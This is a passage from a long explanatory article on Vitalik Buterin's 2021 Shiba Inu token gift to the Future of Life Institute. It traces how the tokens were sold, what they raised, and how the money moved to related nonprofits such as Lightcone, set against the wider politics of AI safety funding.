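# Vitalik Buterin's Donation to the Future of Life Institute: Where the Money Went and What It Changed in AI Safety Politics

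## AI safety funding before the gift

In May 2021 Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, gave a large amount of Shiba Inu tokens to the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a US nonprofit that makes grants and campaigns on risks from AI, nuclear weapons and biotechnology. Shiba Inu is a memecoin, a cryptocurrency that started as a joke and whose price depends on how much attention it gets. FLI recorded the gift at $665.8 million, nearly fifty times all its previous income combined.

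Before the gift, the largest funder of AI safety, the work of preventing catastrophes from advanced AI, was Open Philanthropy, which renamed itself Coefficient Giving in 2025. It grew up alongside effective altruism, a movement that tries to do the most good with given resources. It spends mainly the money of the Facebook co-founder Dustin Moskovitz and his wife, Cari Tuna, through their foundation, Good Ventures. Buterin's gift mattered well beyond FLI because it made FLI the main AI safety funder and advocate that did not depend on the couple. A second large donor might make the field harder to defund and discredit, or might just give critics another billionaire to point to.

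### The institute up to 2020

Five people founded the Future of Life Institute (FLI) in 2014: Max Tegmark, a cosmologist at MIT; Anthony Aguirre, a physicist at the University of California, Santa Cruz; Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype; Viktoriya Krakovna, who later did AI safety research at DeepMind; and Meia Chita-Tegmark, later a researcher at Tufts University. According to FLI's *About us* page, volunteers ran the organisation at first, and Krakovna coordinated them.

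In January 2015 FLI held a conference in Puerto Rico for AI developers, economists, lawyers and ethicists. Soon afterwards Elon Musk announced that he would give the institute $10 million for research. "Here are all these leading AI researchers saying that AI safety is important," Musk said in the announcement, adding that he agreed with them (Robohub, *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial*, 2015).

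FLI offered about $6 million of this through an open competition, which drew nearly 300 applicants. Open Philanthropy reviewed the applications with help from Dario Amodei, then one of its technical advisers and now the head of the AI company Anthropic. Open Philanthropy concluded that good proposals would otherwise go unfunded and added $1,186,000 of its own. FLI funded 37 projects, including three on how AI systems could learn people's preferences from their behaviour. Oxford Martin School's *Musk aims to save world from evil AI* lists $136,000 for a study of keeping AI weapons under human control and $1.5 million for a research centre that Oxford and Cambridge would run.

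Musk's terms affected which projects FLI could choose. The money had to go out evenly, at $2 million a year for three years, but applicants could ask for one, two or three years of support. Each one-year project FLI approved left matching money in the later years unassigned. Open Philanthropy's staff suggested that some applicants spread their projects over a longer period, and its own grant made room for short ones.

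The Future of Life Institute (FLI) was already campaigning in these years, on very little money. Its *Our history* lists a 2017 conference at Asilomar in California, which produced principles for AI development, and *Slaughterbots*, a short film about autonomous weapons from the same year. A second grant programme followed in 2018. In June 2020 FLI published an open letter urging the European Commission to consider future AI capabilities in its regulation and to resist industry lobbying.

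The figures below come from the tax filings collected in ProPublica's *Future Of Life Institute*.

| Year | Revenue | Spending | Net assets at year end |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $0.20 million | $0.02 million | $0.18 million |
| 2015 | $2.11 million | $1.70 million | $0.58 million |
| 2016 | $3.29 million | $2.71 million | $1.16 million |
| 2017 | $2.31 million | $1.95 million | $1.51 million |
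| 2018 | $2.72 million | $2.99 million | $1.24 million |
| 2019 | $2.38 million | $1.28 million | $2.35 million |
| 2020 | $0.48 million | $0.47 million | $2.36 million |

FLI reported no spending on salaries in any of these years. Its income totaled about $13.5 million and had fallen to almost nothing by 2020.

Some of that income came from Open Philanthropy, a funder FLI would later stand apart from. Open Philanthropy's *Future of Life Institute* lists six grants up to 2020, totalling $1,912,000, about a seventh of FLI's total income. The 2020 grant of $176,000 equalled more than a third of FLI's revenue for that year. EA Forum's *Future of Life Institute* also lists $500,000 from the Survival and Flourishing Fund, whose main donor, Tallinn, is an FLI director.

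### What the law lets each kind of organisation do

FLI is a 501(c)(3) under US tax law, so donors can deduct their gifts from their taxable income, but FLI may lobby lawmakers only within limits. A 501(c)(4) may lobby without a cap, but gifts to it are generally not tax-deductible. Advocacy groups often run one of each. A super PAC is a political committee that may raise and spend unlimited sums on elections, as long as it does not coordinate with candidates.

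A donor-advised fund is an account at a sponsoring charity. The sponsor legally owns the money and pays the grants that the adviser recommends. An adviser can therefore have a large influence over money that does not appear in its own accounts. An endowment is money held to fund an organisation over many years. The Future of Life Institute's *Finances* describes part of the Buterin gift as an endowment, but FLI uses the word loosely, for money held largely by other entities.

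### Who paid for AI safety

The field was tiny when FLI began. AI Impacts' *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) put total spending in 2014 at $1.75 million, almost all of it at the Future of Humanity Institute in Oxford and the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in California. By 2016 the total was about $6.6 million, more than fifty organisations had AI safety programmes, and most of the money for technical research at universities came through FLI. These figures are rough, especially for companies, whose spending was estimated partly from conversations with researchers. The article also warned of a possible "funding cliff" in 2018, when the academic grants of the time would all run out.

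According to *Timeline of AI safety*, the investor Peter Thiel seems to have stopped giving to AI safety in the mid-2010s, and in 2017 several people who had become rich through cryptocurrency gave to MIRI, a small precedent for Buterin's gift four years later. Open Philanthropy made AI safety a focus area in 2016 and soon outspent every other funder.

*An overview of the AI safety funding situation*, last updated in January 2025, estimates Open Philanthropy's AI safety grants since 2017 at about $336 million. Tallinn's Survival and Flourishing Fund came second with about $53 million since 2019. The two were closer in some years, such as 2023, when Open Philanthropy spent about $46 million and the Survival and Flourishing Fund about $30 million. Some seemingly separate funders were partly distributing Open Philanthropy's money. The Long-Term Future Fund, which makes small grants to individuals,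 got about 40% of its 2022 funding from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy also provided $5 million of a $20 million programme at the US National Science Foundation.

A single grant could sustain a policy institution. The Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a Georgetown University think tank, opened in 2019 with $55 million from Open Philanthropy and received another $42 million in 2021, as Politico reported in *How a billionaire-backed network of AI advisers took over Washington*.

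The cryptocurrency exchange FTX was briefly a rival funder in 2022. It set up a charitable arm, the Future Fund, in February, which had given roughly $32 million to AI safety projects by August. FTX went bankrupt on 11 November, and many recipients of money paid after 11 August had to return it. The loss of expected future funding was larger. *Observations on the funding landscape of EA and AI safety* puts that loss, for work on humanity's long-term future, at potentially hundreds of millions of dollars a year.

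Moskovitz later wrote, in the comments on *An update from Good Ventures*, that with FTX's arrival "it felt like plurality was happening", and that the feeling had since gone. He did not mention the Buterin gift there, though it came nine months before the Future Fund and was worth, on paper, about twenty times what the fund paid out for AI safety. The omission is at least a hint that a large sum in FLI's accounts is not the same as a second funder that other groups can rely on.

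### The case against a single donor

Open Philanthropy, the dominant funder, has made this case itself. *AI Safety and Security Need More Funders* (2025) argues that money is less interchangeable in policy work than in delivering services, because a policy group's funding sources affect its standing. A conservative group benefits from recognisably conservative donors, and a group working on European policy benefits from European ones. Many of Open Philanthropy's top grantees want only a minority of their budget to come from any one source. If a group caps Good Ventures' share at half, each dollar from elsewhere lets it accept about one more from Good Ventures. The article is also a pitch to donors whom Open Philanthropy hopes to advise, so its claim that newcomers can find grants two to five times as cost-effective as Good Ventures' marginal ones is probably partly salesmanship. Its admission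 that a concentrated funder has blind spots is harder to explain as salesmanship. Open Philanthropy wrote that it had been slow to expand its technical safety grants and was glad that a smaller, independent fund had been active before it caught up.

Reliance on one donor creates three political weaknesses, and each provides a test of what Buterin's money changed.

Opponents can discredit many groups at once by naming the person who funds them, as Politico's headline about a "billionaire-backed network" did. The tactic takes little effort, and because the link to the donor is real, it works without rebutting the groups' arguments. A second donor helps if some organisations can truthfully say they take no money from Moskovitz and critics then have to address their arguments, but it helps much less if critics just add Buterin to the list of donors they name.

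A major donor can also withdraw. In 2024 Good Ventures announced that it would stop funding a handful of causes that made up less than 5% of its annual grantmaking, though that money could still be a grantee's entire budget. Oliver Habryka, who runs Lightcone Infrastructure, the nonprofit behind the web forum LessWrong, wrote in the same comments that Open Philanthropy had ended its support for everything Lightcone did apart from the forum. The projects affected included Lightspeed Grants, which was meant to make it easier for new donors to enter the field. Moskovitz replied that he also saw problems with having Good Ventures as the sole funder, and accepted much of the responsibility for the lost time. By October 2025 Good Ventures was again open to funding some of the work it had dropped. FTX's collapse was harsher because it also affected money that grantees had already received. It therefore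 matters how much of Buterin's gift FLI managed to secure, and whether other groups could turn to FLI when an established funder pulled out.

Grantees can also censor themselves without being ordered to. Positions they never took leave no record, so the evidence is thin and consists mostly of testimony. Open Philanthropy noticed a mild, related problem in 2015, when it felt that FLI had not drawn enough attention to some weaknesses in the grant competition. It attributed this to FLI's dual role as a partner and a fundraiser. In the 2024 exchange, Moskovitz conceded "a chilling effect from my decisions" and said it was unintended. However, he was relying on Habryka's interpretation of how other people felt, so the concession is weaker evidence than it appears.

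Habryka gave a fuller version in an interview, *Oliver Habryka on OpenPhil and GoodVentures*. He said that Moskovitz grew more worried about reputation around mid-2023 or early 2024, and that Open Philanthropy's staff had too little contact with Good Ventures to argue for exceptions, so a project had to be obviously low-risk. The interviewers called their episode "pretty one sided".

The clearest known limit concerned the political right. In *lukeprog's Quick takes*, Luke Muehlhauser, a senior programme officer at Open Philanthropy, confirmed that Good Ventures did not think itself the right funder for some right-of-centre AI policy advocacy, though he said the boundaries were fuzzy. Some people claimed that Open Philanthropy would fund nobody even close to right of centre. In the forum thread *Has your organisation lost funding due to the Good Ventures*, one person replied, "This is false".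 Another commenter thought the denial should call the claim too strong but acknowledge that Open Philanthropy had become much more hesitant to fund right-leaning political organisations. Muehlhauser hoped for several funders of Good Ventures' size, with different strengths and strategies. The gift helped address this weakness if FLI's money supported alliances and demands that Moskovitz would not fund. But FLI also makes grants, and its grantees have the same reasons to keep quiet about FLI.

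Moskovitz argued that unusual projects, such as research on the moral status of digital minds, harm the whole movement because they encourage the public to think of AI safety as a worry about "Terminator scenarios". He hoped that a wider group of funders would share this burden. But if one project can harm the whole movement, a second funder with bolder tastes can damage the reputation of groups it never funded. One commenter doubted that caution gave much protection, since most of the bad press over the previous year had been about areas that Good Ventures was going to keep funding.

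## How the tokens became cash

Buterin received the tokens he gave to FLI as a gift. Someone using the name Ryoshi created Shiba Inu in August 2020, in imitation of Dogecoin, an older dog-themed memecoin, and sent Buterin half of the supply, about 500 trillion tokens. The other half went into a trading pool on Uniswap, an exchange that runs as a program on the Ethereum blockchain. Ryoshi explained the idea in a joke white paper, the "woofpaper", which included the line "There is no greatness without vulnerability" (quoted in McGregor, Lau and Mukherji, 2021, *Can Shiba Inu coin actually help solve India's COVID-19 crisis?*). Ryoshi wrote that the coin would grow as long as Buterin did not sell.

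The transfer was partly marketing, as the creators wanted to advertise that "Vitalik owns half our supply", according to Malwa (2026), in *Vitalik Buterin recounts how shiba inu tokens became a $1 billion AI*. The project's website described Buterin's half as "burned", meaning permanently out of circulation, according to The Block's *Vitalik Buterin donates more than $60M to charity after selling meme tokens*. Buterin owned about $1.3 billion of ether, Ethereum's own currency, so the creators presumably assumed that he would never bother to sell the joke tokens.

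He had already sold one such gift. In late 2020, a project called Tellor put about $50,000 of its tokens in his wallet and told everyone he was a supporter, and he sold them publicly as soon as he noticed. Ryoshi's tokens were harder to sell because they went to his "cold" wallet. The private key to a cold wallet, the long secret number that controls the money, never touches a computer connected to the internet. Buterin said in a June 2021 interview (*Vitalik Buterin*, Lex Fridman Podcast) that he had split the key into two numbers, each on its own piece of paper. He had one with him, and the other was in Canada, which pandemic travel rules kept him from visiting.

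SHIB's price then rose nearly 900% in two weeks and peaked on 10 May 2021 at $0.00003791, or about $38 per million tokens, according to CoinDesk's *Vitalik Buterin Burns $6B in SHIB Tokens* (2021). At that price, Buterin's half of the supply was worth about $19 billion on paper.

### Five days in May

Buterin bought a new laptop, phoned his family in Canada and had them read out their number, which he added to his own to get the key. He first moved his ether, about 325,000 coins, to a new wallet that needed several people's approval for each payment. He then put the old key on his everyday computer, where he could trade quickly but less safely. He found the two days of work stressful, partly because a bug in the new wallet could have cost him his own fortune.

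Buterin started selling on 12 May. According to The Block, he ended up with 15,719 ether, worth about $63 million, but 13,291 of that came from withdrawing ether from Uniswap's pools. Selling the memecoins Shiba Inu, Akita Inu and Dogelon Mars therefore brought in only about 2,400 ether, or just under $10 million. He gave most of the ether to GiveWell, which evaluates charities, and 1,050 ether, about $4 million, to the AI safety institute MIRI.

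In the forum thread *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell*, one commenter wrote that several members of effective altruist investing groups had contacted Buterin or people who knew him, but was unsure how much influence they had.

The same day, Buterin sent about 50.6 trillion Shiba Inu tokens to CryptoRelief, a fund for India's Covid crisis. Sandeep Nailwal, a co-founder of the blockchain company Polygon, had set up the fund less than three weeks before. Shiba Inu's price fell 33%, erasing nearly $4 billion of its market value, McGregor and colleagues reported. Akita Inu fell 44% and Dogelon Mars 57%. Ether fell about 10% over roughly the same period, so Buterin did not cause all of the drop. He had sold only 660 billion Shiba Inu tokens, about 0.1% of his holding, and CryptoRelief was still working out how to sell its share. Much of the fall probably came from other holders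 selling because they expected large sales to follow.

Late on 16 May he destroyed more than 410 trillion tokens, 90% of what he had left, by sending them to an address nobody can spend from. "I don't *want* to be a locus of power of that kind," he wrote in a note attached to a transaction. He planned to give the remaining tenth to a charity, not yet chosen, that also worked to prevent large-scale loss of life but had "a more long-term orientation".

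Buterin chose FLI, which, according to Malwa, had shown him a roadmap covering all the major existential risks, as well as work on peace and better public reasoning. FLI describes the donation as "unconditional", so the roadmap did not bind it, which matters for Buterin's later complaint that FLI had changed course. In his 2026 account, Buterin said he had split his remaining tokens in half between CryptoRelief and FLI. That account omits the tokens he burned, but the two shares were similar. If the 410 trillion tokens he burned were 90% of what he then held, FLI received about 46 trillion.

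### Why a quoted price is not what a seller gets

The quoted price of a token is the price in the latest trade, however small that trade was. A holding's paper value is that price multiplied by the number of tokens held, which assumes that every token could be sold at that price.

Uniswap makes the problem easy to calculate. Traders there deal with a pool that holds two assets, such as Shiba Inu and ether, and the pool follows a simple rule:

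x × y = k

Here x is the amount of Shiba Inu in the pool, y is the amount of ether (counted in dollars below) and k is a number that trades leave unchanged. The price of a token is y divided by x. When someone sells tokens to the pool, x rises, so y must fall, and the seller receives the ether that leaves the pool.

In a hypothetical pool with 1 trillion tokens and $20 million of ether, the price is $20 per million tokens, and k is 1 × 20 = 20, with tokens in trillions and ether in millions of dollars. Someone then sells the pool another 1 trillion tokens, worth $20 million at the quoted price. The pool now holds 2 trillion tokens, so its ether must fall to $10 million to keep k at 20 (2 × 10). The seller gets the other $10 million, half the quoted value, and the price falls 75%, to $5 per million tokens.

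The table shows the same pool with sales of different sizes, ignoring the exchange's small fee.

| Tokens sold | Quoted value | Seller receives | Price afterwards, per million tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 trillion | $2 million | $1.8 million | $16.50 |
| 1 trillion | $20 million | $10 million | $5 |
| 46 trillion | $920 million | $19.6 million | about 1 cent |

The pool cannot pay out more than the $20 million it holds, however many tokens the seller brings. In one real case, Buterin gave 49 trillion Akita Inu tokens to a grants programme for Ethereum projects. The Block estimated that the gift, worth $443 million on paper, would fetch only about $5 million on Uniswap.

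Buterin reasoned similarly about Shiba Inu. He expected FLI to raise between $10 million and $25 million because there were so few buyers at the quoted price. He gave that range in 2026, however, and was less definite at the time. In the Lex Fridman Podcast interview, he said he had "no idea" whether the market would crash after $1 million of sales or $10 million, or whether a charity might get as much as $200 million. A commenter in *Vitalik Buterin just donated $54M in ETH to GiveWell* was more hopeful and guessed that the Indian fund would get at least $500 million.

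The formula describes a single sale, and a seller can raise much more by spreading sales over time. After the big sale in the example, tokens cost $5 per million in the pool and perhaps still close to $20 on other exchanges. Traders buy the cheaper tokens and resell them elsewhere, which puts ether back into the pool. If the pool recovered completely after every sale, ten sales of 0.1 trillion tokens would raise about $18 million, compared with $10 million for selling the same amount at once. This only works while new buyers keep arriving on some exchange. They were still arriving in May 2021, when the large exchanges Binance and Huobi had just begun to list the coin.

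### How the charities sold

Neither Malwa nor Brendan Bordelon, the Politico reporter who later made the size of the gift widely known, said who sold FLI's tokens. Much more is public about CryptoRelief's sale of a slightly larger batch, so that sale is the best available guide to how such a sale could work.

CryptoRelief sold the tokens through Wintermute, a London market maker (a trading firm that constantly offers to buy and sell assets on many exchanges). Its chief executive, Evgeny Gaevoy, offered to do the job at cost. He told DL News (*Vitalik's $1bn crypto maze*) that the firm expected to recover about half of the tokens' paper value at best, and that he saw the job as a chance to test its trading algorithms. Wintermute sold the tokens in batches on exchanges run by companies and on automated ones like Uniswap. It sent the proceeds to CryptoRelief as stablecoins, which are tokens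 designed to stay worth one dollar, and other firms exchanged those for dollars in a bank account.

The first batch, 5 trillion tokens, raised $82.9 million, or almost $17 per million tokens, according to Circle's *How Wintermute is using USDC to convert crypto into life-saving equipment*. Circle was advertising its own stablecoin, which Wintermute used, but its figures are consistent with the others. Wintermute got this price during a crash across the cryptocurrency market in late May. By 16 June, about five weeks after the gift, CryptoRelief had turned more than $275 million of cryptocurrency into stablecoins, according to The Block's *How India's Crypto Covid Relief Fund is cashing out* (2021). The last 10.1 trillion tokens raised $76.2 million, or about $7.50 per million, AMBCrypto reported. In all, CryptoRelief got $463.9 million for tokens that had been worth $1.02 billion on paper.

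The buyers of Shiba Inu supplied that money, and some holders were angry. One complained on CryptoRelief's chat server that people were losing "their life savings". Others took the donation as an endorsement. The coin's official Twitter account said that Buterin had given it "invaluable legitimacy". Eric Wall, a cryptocurrency trader, agreed that the gift had made the coin less likely to disappear quickly, though he thought this was bad. The publicity may have helped both charities find buyers. The burn removed about 40% of all tokens but probably helped less than one might expect, since CoinDesk found no significant effect on the price.

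FLI's sale can be dated only roughly. It cannot have begun before the second half of May, when Buterin was still choosing a charity. By early June he had spoken with some of the charities and was "impressed by just how much money they managed to get", though he did not say which ones.

FLI's 2021 tax return, which ProPublica summarises, suggests that FLI had sold most of the tokens by the end of the year. FLI started 2021 with $2.4 million, took in $549.5 million after losses on sales, and spent $16.1 million. That should have left about $535.8 million, and FLI reported $537.1 million. The difference leaves only about $1.2 million for changes in the value of assets it still held. If FLI had still held a large amount of such a volatile coin, that adjustment would normally have been bigger, unless FLI recorded the tokens at their original value.

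### $665.8 million, $542 million or $500 million

Charities normally record donated assets at their market value on the day they receive them. FLI's figure of $665.8 million works out at about $14.50 per million tokens if it received 46 trillion, which is close to the price of about $16 that CoinDesk gave on 17 May. The $665.8 million was a paper value, and FLI received less than that in cash.

The return for 2021 also shows a net loss of $123.6 million on sales of assets. Subtracting that from $665.8 million leaves about $542 million, which is probably close to what the tokens raised. Buterin put the amount at roughly $500 million. He may have been rounding, or $542 million may be a little high. The Future of Life Institute's *2023 financial statement* records a further loss of $150.8 million on investments in 2022. If part of that came from tokens FLI had not yet sold, the sales raised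 less than $542 million. If FLI had already sold them all, the loss was on whatever it bought with the proceeds. Either way, the gift lost a good deal more of its value in 2022.

| | CryptoRelief | FLI |
|---|---|---|
| Tokens received | about 51 trillion | about 46 trillion |
| Paper value when given | $1.02 billion | $665.8 million |
| Raised from sales | $463.9 million | about $542 million |
| Share of paper value | 45% | 81% |
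| Raised per million tokens | about $9 | about $12 |

FLI's percentage was much better partly because of timing. CryptoRelief received its tokens on 12 May, soon after the peak, while FLI recorded its own after the price had fallen further. But FLI also seems to have got about 30% more for each token, so whoever sold them was either lucky or very skilled.

The "$1 billion AI policy war chest" in the headline of Malwa's article combines what the two charities raised. Only about half went to FLI, and CryptoRelief's share had nothing to do with AI.

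### How the public found out

Anyone could see the transfer on the blockchain in May 2021, but the record showed only the recipient's address, not its name. On the Lex Fridman Podcast that June, Buterin said a second group had received a batch of tokens, but he would not name it because he thought it wanted to make its own announcement.

Later in 2021 FLI announced a $25 million grant programme funded by the gift. This was less than 4% of the value FLI had recorded for the gift, but it was also the most Buterin had expected the tokens to raise, so an outsider who knew only about the programme could reasonably have taken it for most of the gift.

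FLI's tax return for the year reported $670.5 million in contributions. Subtracting the valuation of Buterin's tokens, about $665.8 million, leaves about $4.7 million from everyone else. The summary on ProPublica doesn't name donors, but FLI named Buterin in a 2023 filing to the European Union's transparency register, where it valued the tokens at €603 million. This is almost certainly the same valuation converted to euros, since the two figures match at about $1.10 to the euro, roughly the exchange rate in 2023.

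Few people noticed the filing until March 2024, nearly three years after the gift, when *The little-known AI group that got $660 million* (Bordelon, 2024) reported it. FLI's spokesperson, Ben Cumming, gave Bordelon the figure of $665.8 million. Bordelon called the money "previously unreported" and compared FLI's resources with those of the Brookings Institution, a large Washington think tank. FLI had disclosed the amount in official filings but had not publicised it. Before the article appeared, an AI safety group looking for an alternative to Open Philanthropy had little reason to think that FLI had received half a billion dollars, and FLI's opponents had little reason to bring up Buterin.

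## Who holds the money and who controls it

By the time Bordelon's article appeared in March 2024, FLI no longer had the money. Its net assets had fallen from $537.1 million at the start of 2022 to $11.6 million by the end of that year and $1.2 million a year later. FLI had lost part of the gift on investments and granted most of the rest to other organisations. About half of the grant money went to two new nonprofits run by FLI's directors. Future of Life Institute's *2022 Annual Report* (2023) mentions "a major organizational restructuring" that year, as FLI grew from a mostly volunteer group into an international organisation with paid staff.

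### The 2022 transfers

Future of Life Institute's *Statements of Financial Position* gives the totals for the year.

| FLI in 2022 | Amount |
|---|---|
| Net assets on 1 January | $537.1 million |
| Donations, interest and dividends | +$4.4 million |
| Losses on investments | −$150.8 million |
| Grants | −$372.7 million |
| Programmes and administration | −$6.3 million |
| Net assets on 31 December | $11.6 million |

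FLI's investment losses came to 28% of what it had at the start of the year. About $90 million came from selling assets for less than their recorded value, according to ProPublica, and the rest came from falling prices. The S&P 500, an index of large US companies, fell about 19% in 2022, so FLI probably held something riskier than an ordinary share fund, perhaps including unsold tokens.

US charities name the organisations they fund on Form 990, their annual tax return, and several websites republish the data. Kindora, a database for people looking for grants, lists $162,587,667 from FLI to establish the Lightcone Foundation, a nonprofit registered in Nevada. The foundation has no connection to Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs LessWrong. Kindora also lists $25,025,000 from FLI to establish the Future of Life Foundation (FLF), a sister organisation that starts new nonprofits.

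Both grants date from 2022, not 2025 as Kindora lists them. Lightcone's 2022 return, republished by Siviq, shows $162,587,667 in contributions from related organisations, and Cause IQ shows $25,025,000 in contributions to FLF that year. According to Siviq, FLF spent none of its money in 2022 because it had only just started.

Lightcone received $112.6 million of its money as publicly traded securities and apparently the other $50 million in cash. It gave away $10 million, lost $5.6 million on paper and finished 2022 with $147.7 million.

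The $10 million went to a donor-advised fund at the Silicon Valley Community Foundation, a large sponsor of such funds. Lightcone told the tax authority that it "closely advises and monitors" how the fund distributes the money. FLI had made a grant of the same size to the same foundation a year earlier. Kindora dates that grant to 2024, but it is consistent with the $13.37 million in grants to three organisations that Intellispect lists for 2021.

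Lightcone and FLF received $187.6 million of FLI's 2022 grants, which leaves $185.1 million. Kindora lists a few smaller grants that could date from 2022, but they add up to less than $7 million. So at least $178 million, a third of what FLI had at the start of the year, has no recipient listed in Kindora's data.

A donor-advised fund is the most likely destination, since FLI and Lightcone both used one around that time. But a grant to an American sponsor should appear in the same list as the grant to Lightcone, so either Kindora's list is incomplete or the money went somewhere else. It may have gone to a foreign organisation, because charities report foreign grants by region and the public version of the return omits the recipients' names.

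### How the money comes back

Lightcone now pays for almost everything FLI does. FLI's *Audited Financial Statements* covers 2023 and 2024, and its *Financial Statements* covers 2025.

| Year | From Lightcone | From all other donors | FLI's spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | $4.25 million | $624,714 | $16.3 million |
| 2024 | $21.05 million | $86,620 | $17.4 million |
| 2025 | $45.2 million | $36,821 | $46.2 million |

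In 2023, FLI and Lightcone each gave the other money. Kindora lists a second grant from FLI to Lightcone, of $6.5 million. The grant is missing from Lightcone's 2022 return and matches nothing in FLI's 2024 grants, so it almost certainly belongs to 2023. If so, FLI sent Lightcone about $2.3 million more than it received from Lightcone that year, while paying most of its own costs by selling investments it had kept. By the end of 2023, FLI's own funds were nearly gone, and it has depended on Lightcone since.

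In 2023 and 2024 Lightcone paid in securities, which FLI sold when it needed cash. In 2025 FLI's spending more than doubled, mainly because the amount it gave to other organisations rose from $7.3 million to $26.7 million. Its own reserves stayed small, with net assets of $4.3 million at the end of 2025, enough for about five weeks at that year's rate of spending.

The 2025 audit notes that one donor supplied 99% of FLI's revenue and that FLI did no fundraising. On its *Finances* page, however, FLI writes that it "continually aims to diversify its funding" and mentions more than 1,500 donations since its founding. In 2025 all donors apart from Lightcone gave less than a tenth of what FLI paid its executive director the year before.

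FLI leaves Lightcone out when it describes its income to the public. InfluenceWatch, a conservative website that profiles advocacy groups, repeats FLI's figure of $624,714 for 2023, and FLI's own website put its 2024 income from "individual and new donors" at $85,000. Audited donations for those years were $4.9 million and $21.1 million. FLI wrote that the 2024 gap between income and spending "was covered out of our endowment". It thus describes a grant from Lightcone as a withdrawal from its own savings, while the accounts record it as a gift from a separate organisation. The accounts correctly show who owns the money, but FLI's description is closer to how the arrangement works, because much the same people run both organisations.

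### The same people on each board

The table combines FLI's 2024 return, Lightcone's 2022 return and Cause IQ's list of FLF's officers.

| | FLI | Lightcone | FLF (officers only) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max Tegmark | President | President | |
| Anthony Aguirre | Executive director | Secretary | President |
| Meia Chita-Tegmark | Secretary | Treasurer | Treasurer |
| Jaan Tallinn | Director | Director | |
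| Viktoriya Krakovna | Director | | |

Tegmark, Aguirre and Chita-Tegmark hold three of the five board seats at FLI and held three of the four at Lightcone in 2022. Tegmark and Chita-Tegmark are married, which both organisations disclose. If the three agree, they can decide how much Lightcone gives and what FLI does with the money.

US tax rules don't count directors as independent if they take a salary from the charity or a related one, and a close relative's pay can also disqualify them. FLI reported two independent directors out of five in 2024, according to Siviq, and Lightcone reported one out of four in 2022. By elimination, the independent directors are probably Tallinn and Krakovna at FLI and Tallinn at Lightcone.

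The directors worked unpaid until 2021. In 2022, the first full year after the gift, FLI paid Tegmark $466,421, Aguirre $391,144 and Chita-Tegmark $91,827. Aguirre's pay and benefits reached $513,622 in 2024, while Tegmark got $457,840 from a related organisation and nothing from FLI. In 2025, according to its audit, FLI also paid an unnamed board member $333,185 in consulting fees. FLI told the tax authority that a subcommittee of independent board members sets pay by looking at what nonprofits of similar size pay and what people earned in their previous jobs.

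Aguirre also sits on the boards of at least seven other nonprofits. Besides Lightcone and FLF, the 2025 audit lists Future of Life Europe, Future of Life Asia, Future of Life Action and Research, Wise Ancestors and the Windfall Trust. Some of these organisations share costs. At the end of 2025, FLF owed FLI $959,308, mostly for payroll and other bills FLI had paid on its behalf, and FLI owed FLF $430,343 for consultants.

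FLF is formally at the centre of the group, though it is much smaller than Lightcone. FLI and Lightcone are both "supporting organisations" of FLF, meaning they exist to help it carry out its mission. Both are Type II, a category in which the same people control the supporting charity and the one it supports. On its 2024 return, FLI reported all $17.4 million of its spending as support for FLF, even though most of it paid for FLI's own staff, campaigns and grants.

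The reason is probably tax status. A charity that gets nearly all its money from one source usually becomes a private foundation. Private foundations have to pay out about 5% of their assets each year, and a heavy tax effectively stops them from lobbying. A charity can avoid this by showing broad public support, which would be hard for FLI after a gift the size of Buterin's, or by becoming a supporting organisation. According to the 2025 audit, FLI's status is based on the supporting-organisation section of the tax code. FLI can therefore keep lobbying, within the limits for a 501(c)(3), while relying on one very large gift.

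### What "unconditional" means for Buterin

Buterin's gift was neither conditional nor restricted under US accounting rules. A gift is conditional if the charity has to meet some requirement before it can keep the money, and restricted if the donor limits what the charity may use the money for, or when. FLI calls the gift unconditional, and Intellispect's copy of the 2021 balance sheet lists all $537.1 million under "net assets without donor restrictions".

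Buterin therefore cannot take the money back, approve or veto grants, or appoint directors. FLI says he has "no formal or informal role" in its decisions. If he thinks FLI has abandoned the plans it showed him in 2021, he can complain publicly or decline to give again, as any donor could. The tax authority and state attorneys general can act against a charity that misuses its funds, but a change of strategy within FLI's broad mission would hardly count as misuse.

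When FLI passed some of the money on, it seems to have attached limits that Buterin had not. Lightcone classed all of its $147.7 million at the end of 2022 as donor-restricted, and all the contributions it received that year came from related organisations. The return does not explain the restriction, which may only require the money to support FLF's mission. A donor can usually release a charity from a restriction, and here the donor and the recipient have nearly the same board.

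FLI's policy on donor influence makes an exception for Tallinn, who is both a donor and a director. FLI writes that other donors "do not influence FLI's positions". That seems true of Buterin, but FLI's largest donor is now Lightcone, whose directors also decide FLI's positions. No outsider can cut off FLI's funding as Good Ventures did with some of its grantees. This makes FLI unusually secure, but it also means that no outside funder can threaten to stop paying if FLI uses the money badly.

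### Why "endowment" is a loose description

Strictly, an endowment is money that a donor has told a charity to keep, permanently or for a set period, while spending the income. Charities also use the word for a quasi-endowment, which is money that the board has chosen to set aside in the same way and can later spend.

FLI writes that Buterin's gift "in part serves as an endowment". The 2025 audit shows no donor-restricted funds at FLI, so FLI itself holds no donor-restricted endowment. Charities must also report on Form 990 whether they hold a donor-restricted endowment or a quasi-endowment (money set aside by the board), directly or through a related organisation. FLI answered no for 2024, as did Lightcone for 2022. If those answers are correct, what FLI calls its endowment is an investment fund that Lightcone's directors can spend as fast as they like, within its charitable purpose.

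Lightcone invests the money and pays FLI from it over several years, so "serves as" is still a fair description of its role. But the phrase suggests that the money will last, and at recent rates of spending it will run out.

### How long the money could last

Kindora's most recent data on Lightcone show assets of $174.4 million and expenses of $34.1 million. Kindora labels the filing 2026, but the figures almost certainly describe 2024. The expenses are too low for 2025, when Lightcone gave FLI alone more than $34.1 million, and too high for 2023, because the grants Kindora lists leave at most $25 million for that year.

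Suppose that a fund starts with assets A, earns a return r each year and pays out w at the end of each year. After one year it has A(1 + r) − w, and the same thing happens every year until the money runs out. The fund can make n payments if their total value today equals A:

A = w × (1 − (1 + r)^−n) / r

Solving for n gives the number of years left:

n = −ln(1 − rA/w) / ln(1 + r)

Here ln is the natural logarithm. If the return at least equals the spending (rA ≥ w), the formula has no answer because the fund never runs out.

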